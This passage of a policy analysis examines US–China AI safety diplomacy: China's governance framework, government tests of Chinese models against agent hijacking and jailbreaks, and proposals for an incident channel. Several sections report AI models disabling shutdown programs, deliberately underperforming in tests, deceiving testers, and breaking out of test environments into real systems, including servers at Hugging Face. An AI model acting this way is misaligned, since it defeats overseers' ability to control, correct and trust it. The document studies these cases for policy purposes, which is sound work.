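The main official Chinese document on catastrophic risk is the AI Safety Governance Framework. A national standards committee called TC260 writes it under the CAC's guidance and has updated it every September since 2024. Companies are not legally required to follow it.

The second version, from 2025, covered the loss of human control over AI and the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also acknowledged that open models make it easier for criminals to build malicious models. But it proposed only stronger assessment of how flaws spread from open models, a remedy the Carnegie Endowment (2025) called unsatisfying.

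TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) goes further, warning that AI systems are beginning to improve themselves and that people may lose the ability to predict or control where this leads. It lists models that deceive their testers or hide their abilities, and notes that users can strip the safeguards from an open model and that its developer cannot then update every copy. It also calls for international guidelines on catastrophic risk, but it makes innovation the first priority. Its list of safety risks includes foreign export controls that cut off the supply of chips, so an American negotiator who proposes to discuss the risks in the framework would be inviting a discussion of chips.

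TC260 also published guidelines in September 2025 that sort AI emergencies by type and severity and set out how organisations should respond. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* points out that the guidelines do not explicitly cover the most advanced risks, although the reporting channels they create could later be used for such risks.

Companies and laboratories have taken some voluntary steps besides the Seoul pledges that Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) signed in 2024. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models, the most capable ones at the time. That month the laboratory also tested 18 models in seven areas of risk and found biological and chemical dangers in most of the models and signs that several might deceive people strategically. By October 2026 ByteDance, which owns TikTok, had a new safety department.

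### The route from an idea to a rule

A Chinese scientist might come home from a foreign meeting convinced that companies should test whether their models can help make biological weapons. She could publish a testing method and try it at her institute, but other laboratories probably wouldn't use it unless a standards committee adopted it. The test would become compulsory only if the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) added it to its assessments or the government wrote it into law. The ministries responsible for industry and growth could object to the cost, and only the party leadership could overrule them.

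| Body | What it contributes | Contact with foreign talks |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and institutes, many of them in the China AI Safety and Development Association | Research, test methods and advice | Frequent, mostly in unofficial talks |
| TC260 | The framework and technical standards | Indirect, through scientists who work on its standards |
| CAC | Registration, assessments and enforcement | A supporting role in Geneva in 2024 |
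| Industry and science ministries, planning agency | Industrial policy, research money and economic plans | A supporting role in Geneva, and a science vice minister at some summits |
| Foreign and commerce ministries | Diplomacy and trade policy | They lead or host most official talks |
| Police, state security and the army | Cyber defence, intelligence and military AI | Little that is visible |
| Party leadership | Final decisions | Summits, and Vice Premier He Lifeng's talks with the Americans |

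The officials who negotiate with Americans therefore have little control over Chinese laboratories. Asia Society calls this an "expertise-authority gap" and finds a similar one in Washington. The foreign ministry cannot direct the agencies that regulate AI, and it depends on outside experts for technical advice. Asia Society also notes that some of the most important officials rarely meet foreigners, including Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, who helps oversee the CAC and is well placed to pass its warnings to the top leadership.

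The most promising link is in the standards committee, where Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs the group on AI safety. If foreign experts persuade him of an idea, he can put it into a draft standard. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* lists vice-chairs from organisations including the national cyber emergency centre and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for anticipating the risks of frontier models and for countries to recognise each other's test results. In July 2026 he took part in a forum in Shanghai with Yoshua Bengio and other foreign experts.

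But access to a committee does not guarantee influence over policy. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* says that many academic debates about governing AI have had little effect on the government. Zhou's position is less powerful than that of Evgeny Velikhov, the physicist who personally advised Mikhail Gorbachev.

American policy also hinders some useful contact. In 2025 Washington put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which tests models, on a trade blacklist, which would make it awkward for the academy to join talks. In Asia Society's view, American officials had not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community by mid-2026, even at international meetings that both attended.

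### How Chinese models behave in tests

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has tested several Chinese models. In September 2025 it tested DeepSeek's models for vulnerability to "agent hijacking", in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page to try to make an AI agent obey them instead of its user. NIST reported that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to obey the hidden instructions as leading American ones. Standard tricks for getting around safeguards, known as jailbreaks, drew harmful answers from the DeepSeek model 94 percent of the time, against 8 percent for the American models.

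Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against it. It also refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers used jailbreaks. However, it refused none of the ten tasks that asked it to develop working attacks on known software flaws without stating a malicious purpose. It answered sensitive questions about biology less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

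Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July, also had weak safeguards against hacking. British and American government testers gave it a simulated company network to attack, a 32-step job that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The network had no active defenders, so a real one would have been harder to break into.

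The newest of these tests covers Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine of the research group FAR.AI found that the model complied with only 0.3 percent of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but that a simple workaround raised the rate to as much as 99.4 percent (*A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, 2026).

CAISI is an agency of a rival government and has an interest in finding faults in Chinese models, but it describes its methods in enough detail for others to check much of its work. A more important limitation is that it ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers, without any filters that Z.ai may use in its own service, while it tested the American models with their developers' filters. The comparison is still fair for someone who downloads the model, because nobody can force that person to install a filter.

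Concordia AI tests models independently of both governments. In May 2026, a headline in its *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. An August headline reported that Concordia AI's risk scores had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed an important threshold. A model can therefore get better at refusing harmful requests and still become more dangerous if its abilities grow faster than its safeguards.

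### What Moonshot removed

On 24 October 2026 Moonshot announced that it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the data and exercises used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro, while keeping the model's general programming skills. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This safeguard is more durable than training the model to refuse dangerous requests, because someone who downloads the model would have to teach it what is missing, which is usually harder than removing a refusal.

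After the removal, the model still had the programming skills that hackers also use, and the workaround FAR.AI tested got it to give harmful answers about cyber, chemical and biological attacks.

Even so, this is unilateral adoption, level 3 on the five-level scale, because a Chinese company changed how it trained a model without an agreement requiring it to. Its reasons are less clear. The week before, the Chinese government had proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malicious software and restricting tools that find security flaws. Moonshot must have chosen its training data before then, although it may have known what was coming. British and American tests of Kimi K3 had drawn attention to the model's weak safeguards three months before, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had talked of sanctions on Chinese AI companies, so Moonshot had political and commercial reasons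 to look responsible. Nothing public suggests that a dialogue gave it the idea.

### What made China take these risks more seriously

Official talks can't have contributed much to the changes in China's framework. The two governments held no formal discussion of AI risks between May 2024 and September 2026. TC260 published the first two versions of the framework during that period and the third in the month the talks resumed.

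The development of AI was probably a more important cause. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* attributes the growing Chinese interest mostly to that development, and partly to groups inside China that brought the subject to their leaders' attention. The leaders had put it on the agenda but had not made up their minds.

One warning in the third framework can be traced to its likely source. In a box on unexpected behaviour, TC260 describes models that disabled the program meant to shut them down, deliberately did badly in tests, or broke out of a test environment into real computer systems to improve their scores. The committee attributes these cases to industry reports without naming any company.

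The last case closely resembles an incident OpenAI disclosed earlier in 2026. During a test, one of its models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 3 September Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University discussed the incident in an essay, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), and noted that an open model from Z.ai had helped to contain it. TC260 published its warning the same month. In November the planning agency said developers should disclose incidents, and 凤凰网 linked the timing to the accidents at American companies.

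The Chinese experts who write standards apparently learned of the warning through press coverage of an American company's disclosure, so none of them needed to attend a meeting to hear it. The link to the planning agency's announcement is weaker, because it rests on timing and a journalist's interpretation. Unofficial talks may have made Chinese scientists more willing to believe such reports, since the red lines that scientists proposed in Beijing in 2024 already covered deception. But the account of a real break-in would have been alarming anyway.

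Foreign contact has more clearly influenced institutions. Chinese organisations launched the China AI Safety and Development Association around the Paris summit in February 2025 and described it as the counterpart of other countries' AI safety institutes, according to the Carnegie Endowment's 2025 study of its origins. Andrew Yao, who helps to convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, was one of its senior backers. China would have had less reason to create the association when it did without foreign institutes to match and a summit to appear at. Unlike CAISI, the association is a network that does not test models itself.

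A scandal can also bring Chinese rules closer to foreign ones. In November 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited. Chinese authorities at first praised the work, then punished him after scientists around the world condemned it. The government later outlawed unauthorised editing of genes that pass to children and created a national ethics committee. Foreign criticism probably helped bring about these changes, but Chinese officials also had an embarrassing domestic case to deal with. An AI accident in China might have a similar effect.

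### Are Chinese leaders sincere?

Sceptics think China's safety language is mainly for show. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations sees little willingness in China to make and keep strong international commitments, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*. An analyst quoted in Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) says Beijing used the earlier talks mainly to gather information about the United States. TC260 publishes its framework with a full English translation, so its intended audience clearly includes foreigners.

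A speech about AI safety is weak evidence of whether Beijing is serious about catastrophic risk, because a government that was not serious would probably give one too. Suppose an observer starts with a 50 percent estimate that Beijing is serious. If a serious government would certainly give the speech and an unserious one would give it 90 percent of the time, hearing it raises the estimate only to 53 percent. Blocking the release of a popular Chinese model would be much stronger evidence. If a serious government had a 40 percent chance of doing that and an unserious one had a 5 percent chance, the estimate would rise from 50 to 89 percent.

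China has taken no publicly known step that required as much sacrifice as this. Its draft export controls come closest. They cover 23 AI technologies, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), and could limit what Chinese companies offer abroad. But an account linked to state television soon assured companies that they could keep selling "as usual" (Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). The controls would also keep powerful hacking tools from rivals, which a government might want even if it didn't care about AI safety.

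The companies have made small sacrifices. Moonshot gave up some of its model's ability, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages and withheld the weights until October. A delay of weeks can lose customers in such a fast-moving market. These steps are hard to explain if nobody at the companies takes the danger seriously, though they do not prove that the companies would accept a larger sacrifice.

In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Graham Webster (2026) thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance development and security for open models. Chinese policy has long insisted on both while recognising that they can conflict, and in July 2026 Xi Jinping called for open-source AI and for secure and controllable AI in the same speech. The government probably fears losing control of AI, as it does of most things, but it also wants Chinese models to spread around the world. Foreign arguments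 are more likely to matter while Beijing is still deciding.

### What the United States does not do

American officials would be promoting several norms that their own government does not enforce. Five leading companies voluntarily let CAISI test their models, but CAISI cannot stop a release. An executive order of June 2026 encourages but does not require developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release, mainly to test for hacking abilities. A California law, SB 53, goes further. Since January 2026 it has required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

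| Norm | Practice in China | Practice in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous abilities before release | Testing is compulsory but mainly concerns content | Testing is voluntary and concentrates on security threats |
| Published risk frameworks | Official guidance and a few voluntary documents | Compulsory for the largest developers in California |
| Incident reporting | Guidelines since 2025, with a disclosure duty planned | Compulsory for the largest developers in California |
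| Human control of nuclear launch | Pledged in 2024 | Pledged in 2024 |
| Limits on releasing model weights | Left mostly to companies, which usually publish them | Left to companies, most of which keep their best models closed |

In June 2026 officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while the government carried out the executive order. The following month CAISI still published its findings on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Chinese readers could reasonably conclude that Washington publicises the faults of Chinese models but not those of American ones.

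American companies have also had the most prominent accidents. One was the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic also reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three in which its Claude models had hacked into other organisations' systems. The companies deserve credit for disclosing these incidents, but a Chinese official could fairly ask why China should copy practices that did not prevent them.

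American safety practice also depends heavily on companies controlling who uses their models. Hall (2026) argues in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that the spread of open Chinese models shows the limits of this approach. A filter on an American model offers less protection if a criminal can download a Chinese model that is nearly as good.

### China's own rules for the world

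China is trying to export its own norms. Xi launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and the government published an action plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. A year later Xi attended the conference for the first time, and China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes the new body as part of a Chinese effort to set the rules for AI as well as build it. Beijing wants developing countries to have a say in those rules.

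Technical standards are a less visible way to gain influence. China is leading the development of 78 international AI standards, according to Beijing Review's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). The number is a poor measure of their importance, since a standard may cover file formats or safety tests. Open models may have more influence. 凤凰网 cites a study in which Chinese open models accounted for 17.1 percent of worldwide downloads over the past year, compared with 15.8 percent for American ones. Foreign programmers who build on Chinese models also inherit the original developers' decisions about what a model should refuse.

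Some Chinese proposals go beyond anything Washington has offered. A report from the World Internet Conference, a body close to the CAC, suggested international emergency procedures that could suspend risky experiments and halt the use of a model when a catastrophic danger appears. It also proposed shared testing tools and joint limits on using AI in work on weapons of mass destruction. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* says the report could influence the CAC. Beijing has not adopted these ideas as official policy, and Xiao Qian complains that the government has yet to state publicly what it wants from its talks with the United States. As a result, most of the proposed agenda still comes from the American side.

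## Realistic goals for US–China AI talks

Americans have proposed most of the goals for the talks, and they disagree about which are achievable. Before the September summit, Kimmel asked seven former American officials who had negotiated with China and six people from unofficial AI dialogues to rate twelve topics. Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software. The other group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. All thirteen people came from one diplomat's circle, so they are not a representative sample.

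### Seven goals, from easiest to hardest

The table orders seven goals by how much each would demand of the two governments if they took it seriously.

| Goal | What each side gains | What it must reveal | Can the other side see compliance? | Success by December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning what the other side does | Fewer worst-case guesses about its rival | Procedures, many of them already public | Partly, from how well officials answer questions | Each side can explain how the other decides whether to release a model |
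| Shared terms | Fewer agreements that mean different things to each side | Almost nothing | Yes, in a published text | Both governments use the same definitions in an official document |
| An incident channel that works | Early warning, and less risk of mistaking an accident for an attack | Embarrassing failures | Yes for unanswered messages, no for incidents a side keeps quiet about | Each side has sent a real warning and received a prompt reply |
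| Exchange of testing methods | Better tests | How it tests, but not what it finds | Partly, if companies publish results | A laboratory on each side uses a method it learned from the other |
| Parallel action against non-state misuse | Fewer terrorists and criminals with dangerous AI | Some information about threats | Yes for models that outsiders can test | Leading models in both countries resist the same set of dangerous requests |
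| Mutual pledges | Some reassurance, and a standard to hold the rival to | Little, unless the pledge covers procedures | Rarely | Both governments publish the same specific promise and name an agency to carry it out |
| Verified limits | Confidence that the rival is not secretly racing ahead | Details of data centres, chips and training | Only with methods that are still at an early stage | Scientists from both countries test a method of checking on a harmless model |

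American officials can learn about the Chinese side from talks without believing everything it says. A Chinese official who claims to take biological risks "very seriously" may be bluffing, but Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, argues that a long conversation usually shows whether someone has thought hard about a risk. An American could ask which models the Chinese tested, who ran the tests and what happened when a model failed. In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, suggests that the United States begin with a technical briefing on the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's servers, and let the Chinese ask questions. The briefing would give away little, since OpenAI has already disclosed the incident.

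The two governments need more than a glossary to agree on shared terms. Chinese experts use "loss of control" in several senses, and before the September talks a post from China's state broadcaster asked Washington to distinguish genuine security threats from mere technological competition. The two delegations could independently sort the same ten invented incidents into "threat" and "not a threat" and then compare answers. Any disagreements would show them which part of the definition to fix.

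Action against criminals and terrorists is promising because neither government wants them to have a biological weapon. Kimmel's respondents put chemical, biological and nuclear misuse among the best topics for feasibility and value combined. Xiao considers misuse by non-state actors the clearest opportunity, and suggests agreeing on types of critical infrastructure to protect and on voluntary lists of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. Each government would then deal with its own companies and criminals. But checking would be easier for Americans. They can download and test most leading Chinese models, whereas Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos.

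Mutual pledges come late in the table, even though the two presidents made one in 2024, because pledges that change practice are much harder to agree on. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University wants to extend the nuclear pledge to other nuclear powers and add detailed procedures for assessing risks, according to aisafetychina. He considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so the two countries would have to agree on which uses are acceptable. That would require American and Chinese officers to discuss warning systems they have good reason to keep secret.

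Verified limits are out of reach within a year. Some proposals would have both countries declare their computing power and pause the training of new models by 2029. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause, arguing that China would not join one. Even if both governments wanted limits, they would need a way to measure how much computing power a company had used to train a model, and equipment the company could not tamper with. Research on this can begin before any limits are agreed, much as American and Soviet scientists worked on detecting nuclear tests long before a complete test ban.

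### How far to aim

Sheehan calls his approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own AI safer for its own reasons, whatever the other did, and talks would help both do it better. He treats binding agreements as a bonus and admits that his approach may not be enough. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) take up his idea in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings commentary. They want a regular exchange between technical experts in which neither side gives anything up, and they think the two countries should not aim for a treaty "or even shared norms". They read the nuclear pledge as parallel action too, because each government had its own reasons to keep humans in control and the two negotiated only when and how to say so.

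Parallel action works well for practices that benefit whoever adopts them, such as better filters in a biological laboratory. It works less well for a test that delays a release by three weeks while a competitor takes the customers. Sheehan expects talks to ease the fear of losing ground by showing each side that the other is testing too. But Chinese companies often worry most about each other. A briefing on American practice won't ease that worry, and only the Chinese government can impose the same delay on all of them.

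The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, welcomes talks but advises the United States to sign nothing. Its *AI Dialogue with China* gives two historical warnings. In 1922, five naval powers agreed to limit their battleships. When Japan left the agreement in 1934 and began to build freely, the other four had already spent years planning their fleets around the limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly broke it. R Street expects such problems to be worse with AI, because nothing about a model is as easy to measure as a battleship's tonnage.

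The biological case supports this advice less than it appears to. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, before there was a treaty, because it thought it was better off without them. Soviet cheating was dangerous, but the treaty had not disarmed the Americans. R Street's rule would also have excluded the 1972 naval agreement, which both sides signed and mostly kept because each could see what the other's ships were doing. A better rule is to avoid promises that would be harmful to keep if the other side secretly broke them. That excludes an unverified limit on training AI models but allows a promise to answer the telephone, because the caller knows at once if nobody answers.

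Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden, wants an agreement that constrains China. MacCarthy and Schonander criticise him for making this a goal of the dialogue, but *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire's paper, calls an effective agreement "unattainable" for now. He wants the talks to stay narrow while Washington tightens its chip controls and extends its lead from about eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. He argues that China would then fear American AI enough to want limits on both countries, and would keep its promises for fear of being caught. He and his Brookings critics therefore recommend similar talks for the coming year and disagree mainly about what should follow.

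History gives McGuire some support, since the American lead in technology was one reason the Soviet Union accepted limits on missile defence. But China has so far responded to being behind in nuclear weapons by building more of them, and Kimmel thinks this is the better guide to how it will behave on AI. McGuire's plan would also take years to work, if it works at all, and the dangers may arrive before then. He recognises that a disaster could lead China to negotiate sooner, as the Cuban Missile Crisis did for the superpowers, but rightly does not want to rely on one.

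Some sceptics reject even narrow talks. Force Distance Times' *Cooperate or Compete?* (2024) predicts that Beijing would offer nominal cooperation on safety in return for access to American technology, break its promises and then ask for more. Its main example is the American company Westinghouse, whose reactor China chose for its nuclear programme in 2006. Organisations tied to the Chinese government stole the company's designs, and by 2020 China had a state-owned competitor.

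Westinghouse was selling China the reactor itself. The closest parallel in AI would be a joint venture to build models, which nobody in this debate proposes. The prediction about access to technology is more serious, because Chinese diplomats spent much of the 2024 Geneva meeting complaining about chip controls. But Beijing kept talking after Washington tightened those controls in November, so it probably wants something besides chips, even if only a calmer relationship.

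### What safety cooperation can give away

Talks about safety can leak how to build more capable systems and how capable a country's own systems already are. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) treats these as separate risks, and the second is easy to overlook. For example, an American participant might mention that her laboratory had to replace its hacking test because new models finished it in minutes. Her Chinese counterparts would then learn something about how capable the latest American models are, even though she hadn't explained how to build them.

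The most careful treatment of the problem, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025), considers four dangers of joint work. It might make AI more dangerous everywhere, or help the rival more than oneself. It might expose other secrets, such as weak points in a power grid that researchers describe to test whether AI could attack it. It might also give someone a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software.

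They then assess four areas of work for these dangers. Protocols, such as safety frameworks and definitions of an incident, looked less risky because writing them down mostly organises what both sides already know. Verification research also looked less risky, because confirming what a developer has already said need not reveal anything new. The Open Skies Treaty worked on this principle. It let countries photograph each other's territory from the air, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Shared infrastructure, such as computing power and research software, looked riskier because people can use it for almost anything. Testing models for dangerous abilities also looked riskier, partly because it can involve weapons secrets.

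Verification research also carries risks. An inspector who counts chips in a data centre can also see how the building is guarded, and a country that helps design a verification method could leave a flaw that later lets it cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such methods in public and paying people who find flaws. Their rankings are reasoned judgements about risk and do not measure benefits, so a riskier area could still be worth pursuing.

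*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), from the research organisation RAND, is more cautious. It suggests avoiding technical work and discussing risk-management protocols and incident reporting. It shows how easily safety research can have other uses. Training models on people's ratings of their answers makes the models better behaved, but it also makes them more useful and could teach them Communist Party ideology as easily as American values. A test of hacking ability can become training material for a hacker. Research into how models work internally has occasionally led to more efficient designs, which would especially help Chinese companies that are short of chips. RAND also thinks Americans could learn from China, whose AI regulations already required some form of incident reporting.

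The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects falls in one of the riskier areas. The two governments can reduce the risk by separating how to run a test from what is in it. Officials could safely discuss how many attempts testers should get, how to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities, and who can stop a release after a bad result. They should withhold test questions about pathogens and any unpublished scores.

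American nuclear laboratories have already shown that a safeguard can spread without the weapons secrets behind it. Since April 2024 they have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting. The laboratories and Anthropic also developed filters for dangerous nuclear questions, and other American developers are learning the method behind them, according to Asia Society. Sharing a safeguard with a rival is harder, though, than sharing it with a domestic competitor.

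Much of the useful material is already public. Discussing a published method adds little risk as long as the participants do not go beyond what is in print. The Center for American Progress proposes that both countries publish their latest research on keeping AI under control, and thinks the United States might benefit from doing so even if China did not. For safety methods simple enough to describe in a paper, publishing may be better than a meeting because American companies can decide in advance exactly what to reveal.

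### When a safer rival is worth a stronger one

As a rule of thumb, Sheehan suggests that if a technique would make a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to use it. Whether he is right depends on how much harm comes from accidents and how much from deliberate use, and on how the rival responds.

Suppose accidents involving Chinese AI cost the United States an expected $10 billion a year, and hostile Chinese use of AI costs it another $20 billion. Sharing the technique cuts the cost of accidents by a quarter, to $7.5 billion. If sharing also raises ability by 2 percent and both kinds of harm grow in proportion, accidents cost $7.65 billion and hostile use $20.4 billion. The total falls from $30 billion to about $28 billion. On these assumptions, sharing increases total harm only if hostile use does more than about 12 times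 as much harm as accidents.

| Case | Accidents | Hostile use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States does not share | $10.0 billion | $20.0 billion | $30.0 billion |
| It shares, and harm grows in step with ability | $7.7 billion | $20.4 billion | $28.1 billion |
| It shares, and hostile harm grows ten times as fast as ability | $7.7 billion | $24.0 billion | $31.7 billion |
| It shares, and China uses AI in 50 percent more dangerous settings | $11.5 billion | $20.4 billion | $31.9 billion |

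The third case could arise in a close race, where a small improvement decides which country first gets an important military capability. The fourth is RAND's worry that better "seatbelts and brakes" would encourage China to drive faster, as some people feared with nuclear locks. If the Chinese army puts AI in charge of more weapons because the model is safer, accidents can become more common even though each use is safer. In this example, sharing raises the total once dangerous uses grow by more than about 25 percent.

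Each further technique is also less worth sharing. Suppose the United States keeps sharing techniques like the first, each of which removes a quarter of the remaining accident risk and adds 2 percent to ability. The benefits shrink because fewer accidents are left to prevent, while the danger from a stronger rival keeps growing. With the figures in the second case, the first seven techniques lower the total and the eighth raises it. American officials should therefore judge each technique in light of what they have already shared.

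Chinese researchers might also discover the technique themselves. If they would find it in six months, sharing it now brings forward both the safety benefit and the extra capability by six months. That makes the decision less important but usually doesn't change whether to share. It can when those months matter, for example because a company is about to release a dangerous model or one country is close to a breakthrough. RAND warns that a lead of even a few months could be valuable if AI progress becomes much faster.

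The example shows what to ask about a proposed exchange, even though nobody can measure safety precisely enough to know that a technique makes a model 25 percent safer. The best techniques to share prevent common accidents, add almost nothing to a model's abilities and do not encourage riskier uses. A method for noticing that an AI agent has started to behave strangely may qualify, but a method for making agents reliable enough to command drones probably does not.

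### An incident channel that someone answers

Soon after the Geneva meeting, the risk researcher Christian Ruhl proposed a hotline for AI emergencies in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (2024). By 17 November 2026, the two governments had still not said publicly who would staff their new channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out.

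The most detailed proposal is *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Elmgren and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. It defines an incident as a distinct event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or is tampered with or misused. The event must also endanger life or property and require an urgent, large-scale response. The channel would be used to share technical facts, and arguments about blame would take place elsewhere. If criminals used a free Chinese model to shut down American hospitals, the event would clearly qualify, and nobody would first have to decide whether China was responsible.

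"Urgent" and "large-scale" still leave room for argument during a crisis. The 1972 naval rules avoided this by naming particular acts, and the AI channel could do the same. A short list of triggers might be:

- An AI system is running on computers in the other country and its developer cannot stop it.
- Someone outside government has stolen the weights of a model that its developer considered too dangerous to release.
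- An AI-run attack is disrupting hospitals, power, water or banks and could cross a border.
- There is good evidence that someone is using AI to make a biological or chemical weapon.

Elmgren and Koh would exclude attacks that are clearly the work of a state. That is sensible, since neither government will report its own spying. But in the first hours of an attack nobody may know who is behind it, so governments should send a warning whenever the source is uncertain. A government could abuse this by blaming a runaway AI for an attack it had ordered, so the other side should check any warning and never accept it as proof of innocence.

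Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department and China's foreign ministry run the channel. CAISI, the American testing centre, would give the State Department technical help, and the CAC, China's internet regulator, would help the foreign ministry. The State Department already runs the American end of a centre that exchanges nuclear notifications. The CAC might be a better lead on the Chinese side, because it regulates the companies and is close to the top leadership, while the foreign ministry would have to ask another body what had happened. Civilian agencies are less likely than armed forces to stop answering after a dispute over Taiwan.

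A call on the existing defence line requires 48 hours' notice, and an AI-run attack could spread through thousands of networks in that time. An AI channel would have to be much faster, and the reply times below illustrate by how much.

| Message | Example | Who handles it | When a reply is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine report | An AI agent escaped from a test but harmed nobody | Technical staff | At the next monthly call |
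| Urgent warning | One of the listed triggers has occurred | A duty officer, then a named engineer | Receipt within 30 minutes, technical answer within six hours |
| Continuing emergency | The attack is still spreading | Engineers, with senior officials informed | Every few hours, and a joint review within a month |

The 30-minute reply should only confirm that the message has arrived. Chinese leaders could authorise duty officers in advance to send this reply, so that they don't have to reach a Politburo member first. The six-hour answer would cover a few set questions, such as which model is involved, whether it is still running and how to block it.

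Monthly calls would give the operators practice in telling each other bad news, which the US–China defence line never gave them. Drills would test what the calls don't. Twice a year each side could send an unannounced message, clearly marked as a test, and time the reply. Once a year both could work through the same invented emergency. Xiao has proposed joint or parallel exercises of this kind, and parallel ones would be easier to start with because neither side would have to show the other its command centre. Each side would write down what it would have reported and when, and the two would then compare their records.

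Elmgren also co-wrote a second proposal, with Godek, called *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. It places the channel inside a larger standing dialogue that would define incidents, exchange routine information and review emergencies afterwards. They base its format on the US–China maritime talks of 1998, which is an odd model because those talks did little after the 2001 collision and Beijing cancelled them in 2022. The proposed functions are still sound, and the review is the most worth protecting, as the American and Soviet naval reviews showed.

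The channel will probably fail in some emergencies however well the two governments design it, because Beijing may suspend it or either side may hide an accident out of embarrassment. It would still be worth having if it worked half the time. Monthly calls would cost little, and one timely warning about a spreading attack could save far more than decades of them would cost.

### Should Washington trade chips for safety?

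The two sides left chip controls out of the New York talks in September, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Sheehan, McGuire, and MacCarthy and Schonander all want to keep them out. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations disagrees. Domino Theory reports that he told The Wire China that the controls were "an act of aggression", that they had not stopped China from building powerful AI, and that Washington should consider loosening them in return for a safety pact.

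Sheehan objects that AI safety is a complex, changing problem, and that a country working on it only as a concession will do it badly. Some reforms can still work as concessions. Estonian politicians who disliked the citizenship law that the EU wanted passed it anyway to join. But foreigners could read that law, and officials did not have to rewrite it every few months. A laboratory that runs safety tests only to please Washington can choose easy questions without any American knowing.

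Chips are therefore a poor thing to trade for tests, research or honest reporting. They are better traded for something that outsiders can see and that does not depend on enthusiasm. The obvious candidate is withholding the weights of the most dangerous models, because anyone can check whether they are on the internet. MacCarthy and Schonander reject this bargain on the grounds that China would see it as an attempt to weaken its companies. China would also have to give up a lot, and a company could still leak the weights and claim they were stolen.

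The safety talks should leave chips out for now. If chips are on the table, each side has a reason to withhold useful information as leverage, and AI experts will lose control of the agenda to trade specialists. If Washington ever wants limits on open weights, it could seek them in the trade talks and offer in exchange rented computing power that it can cut off.

Formally separating the subjects will not keep them fully apart. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, argues that tighter controls and accusations of theft make technical talks harder. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts saw the American curbs on AI chips in November as a test of the truce between the two countries. Xiao asks both governments to avoid new sanctions just before a round of talks. Washington could agree to this without losing much, since delaying a new rule by a few weeks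 rarely weakens it much.

### Who should attend

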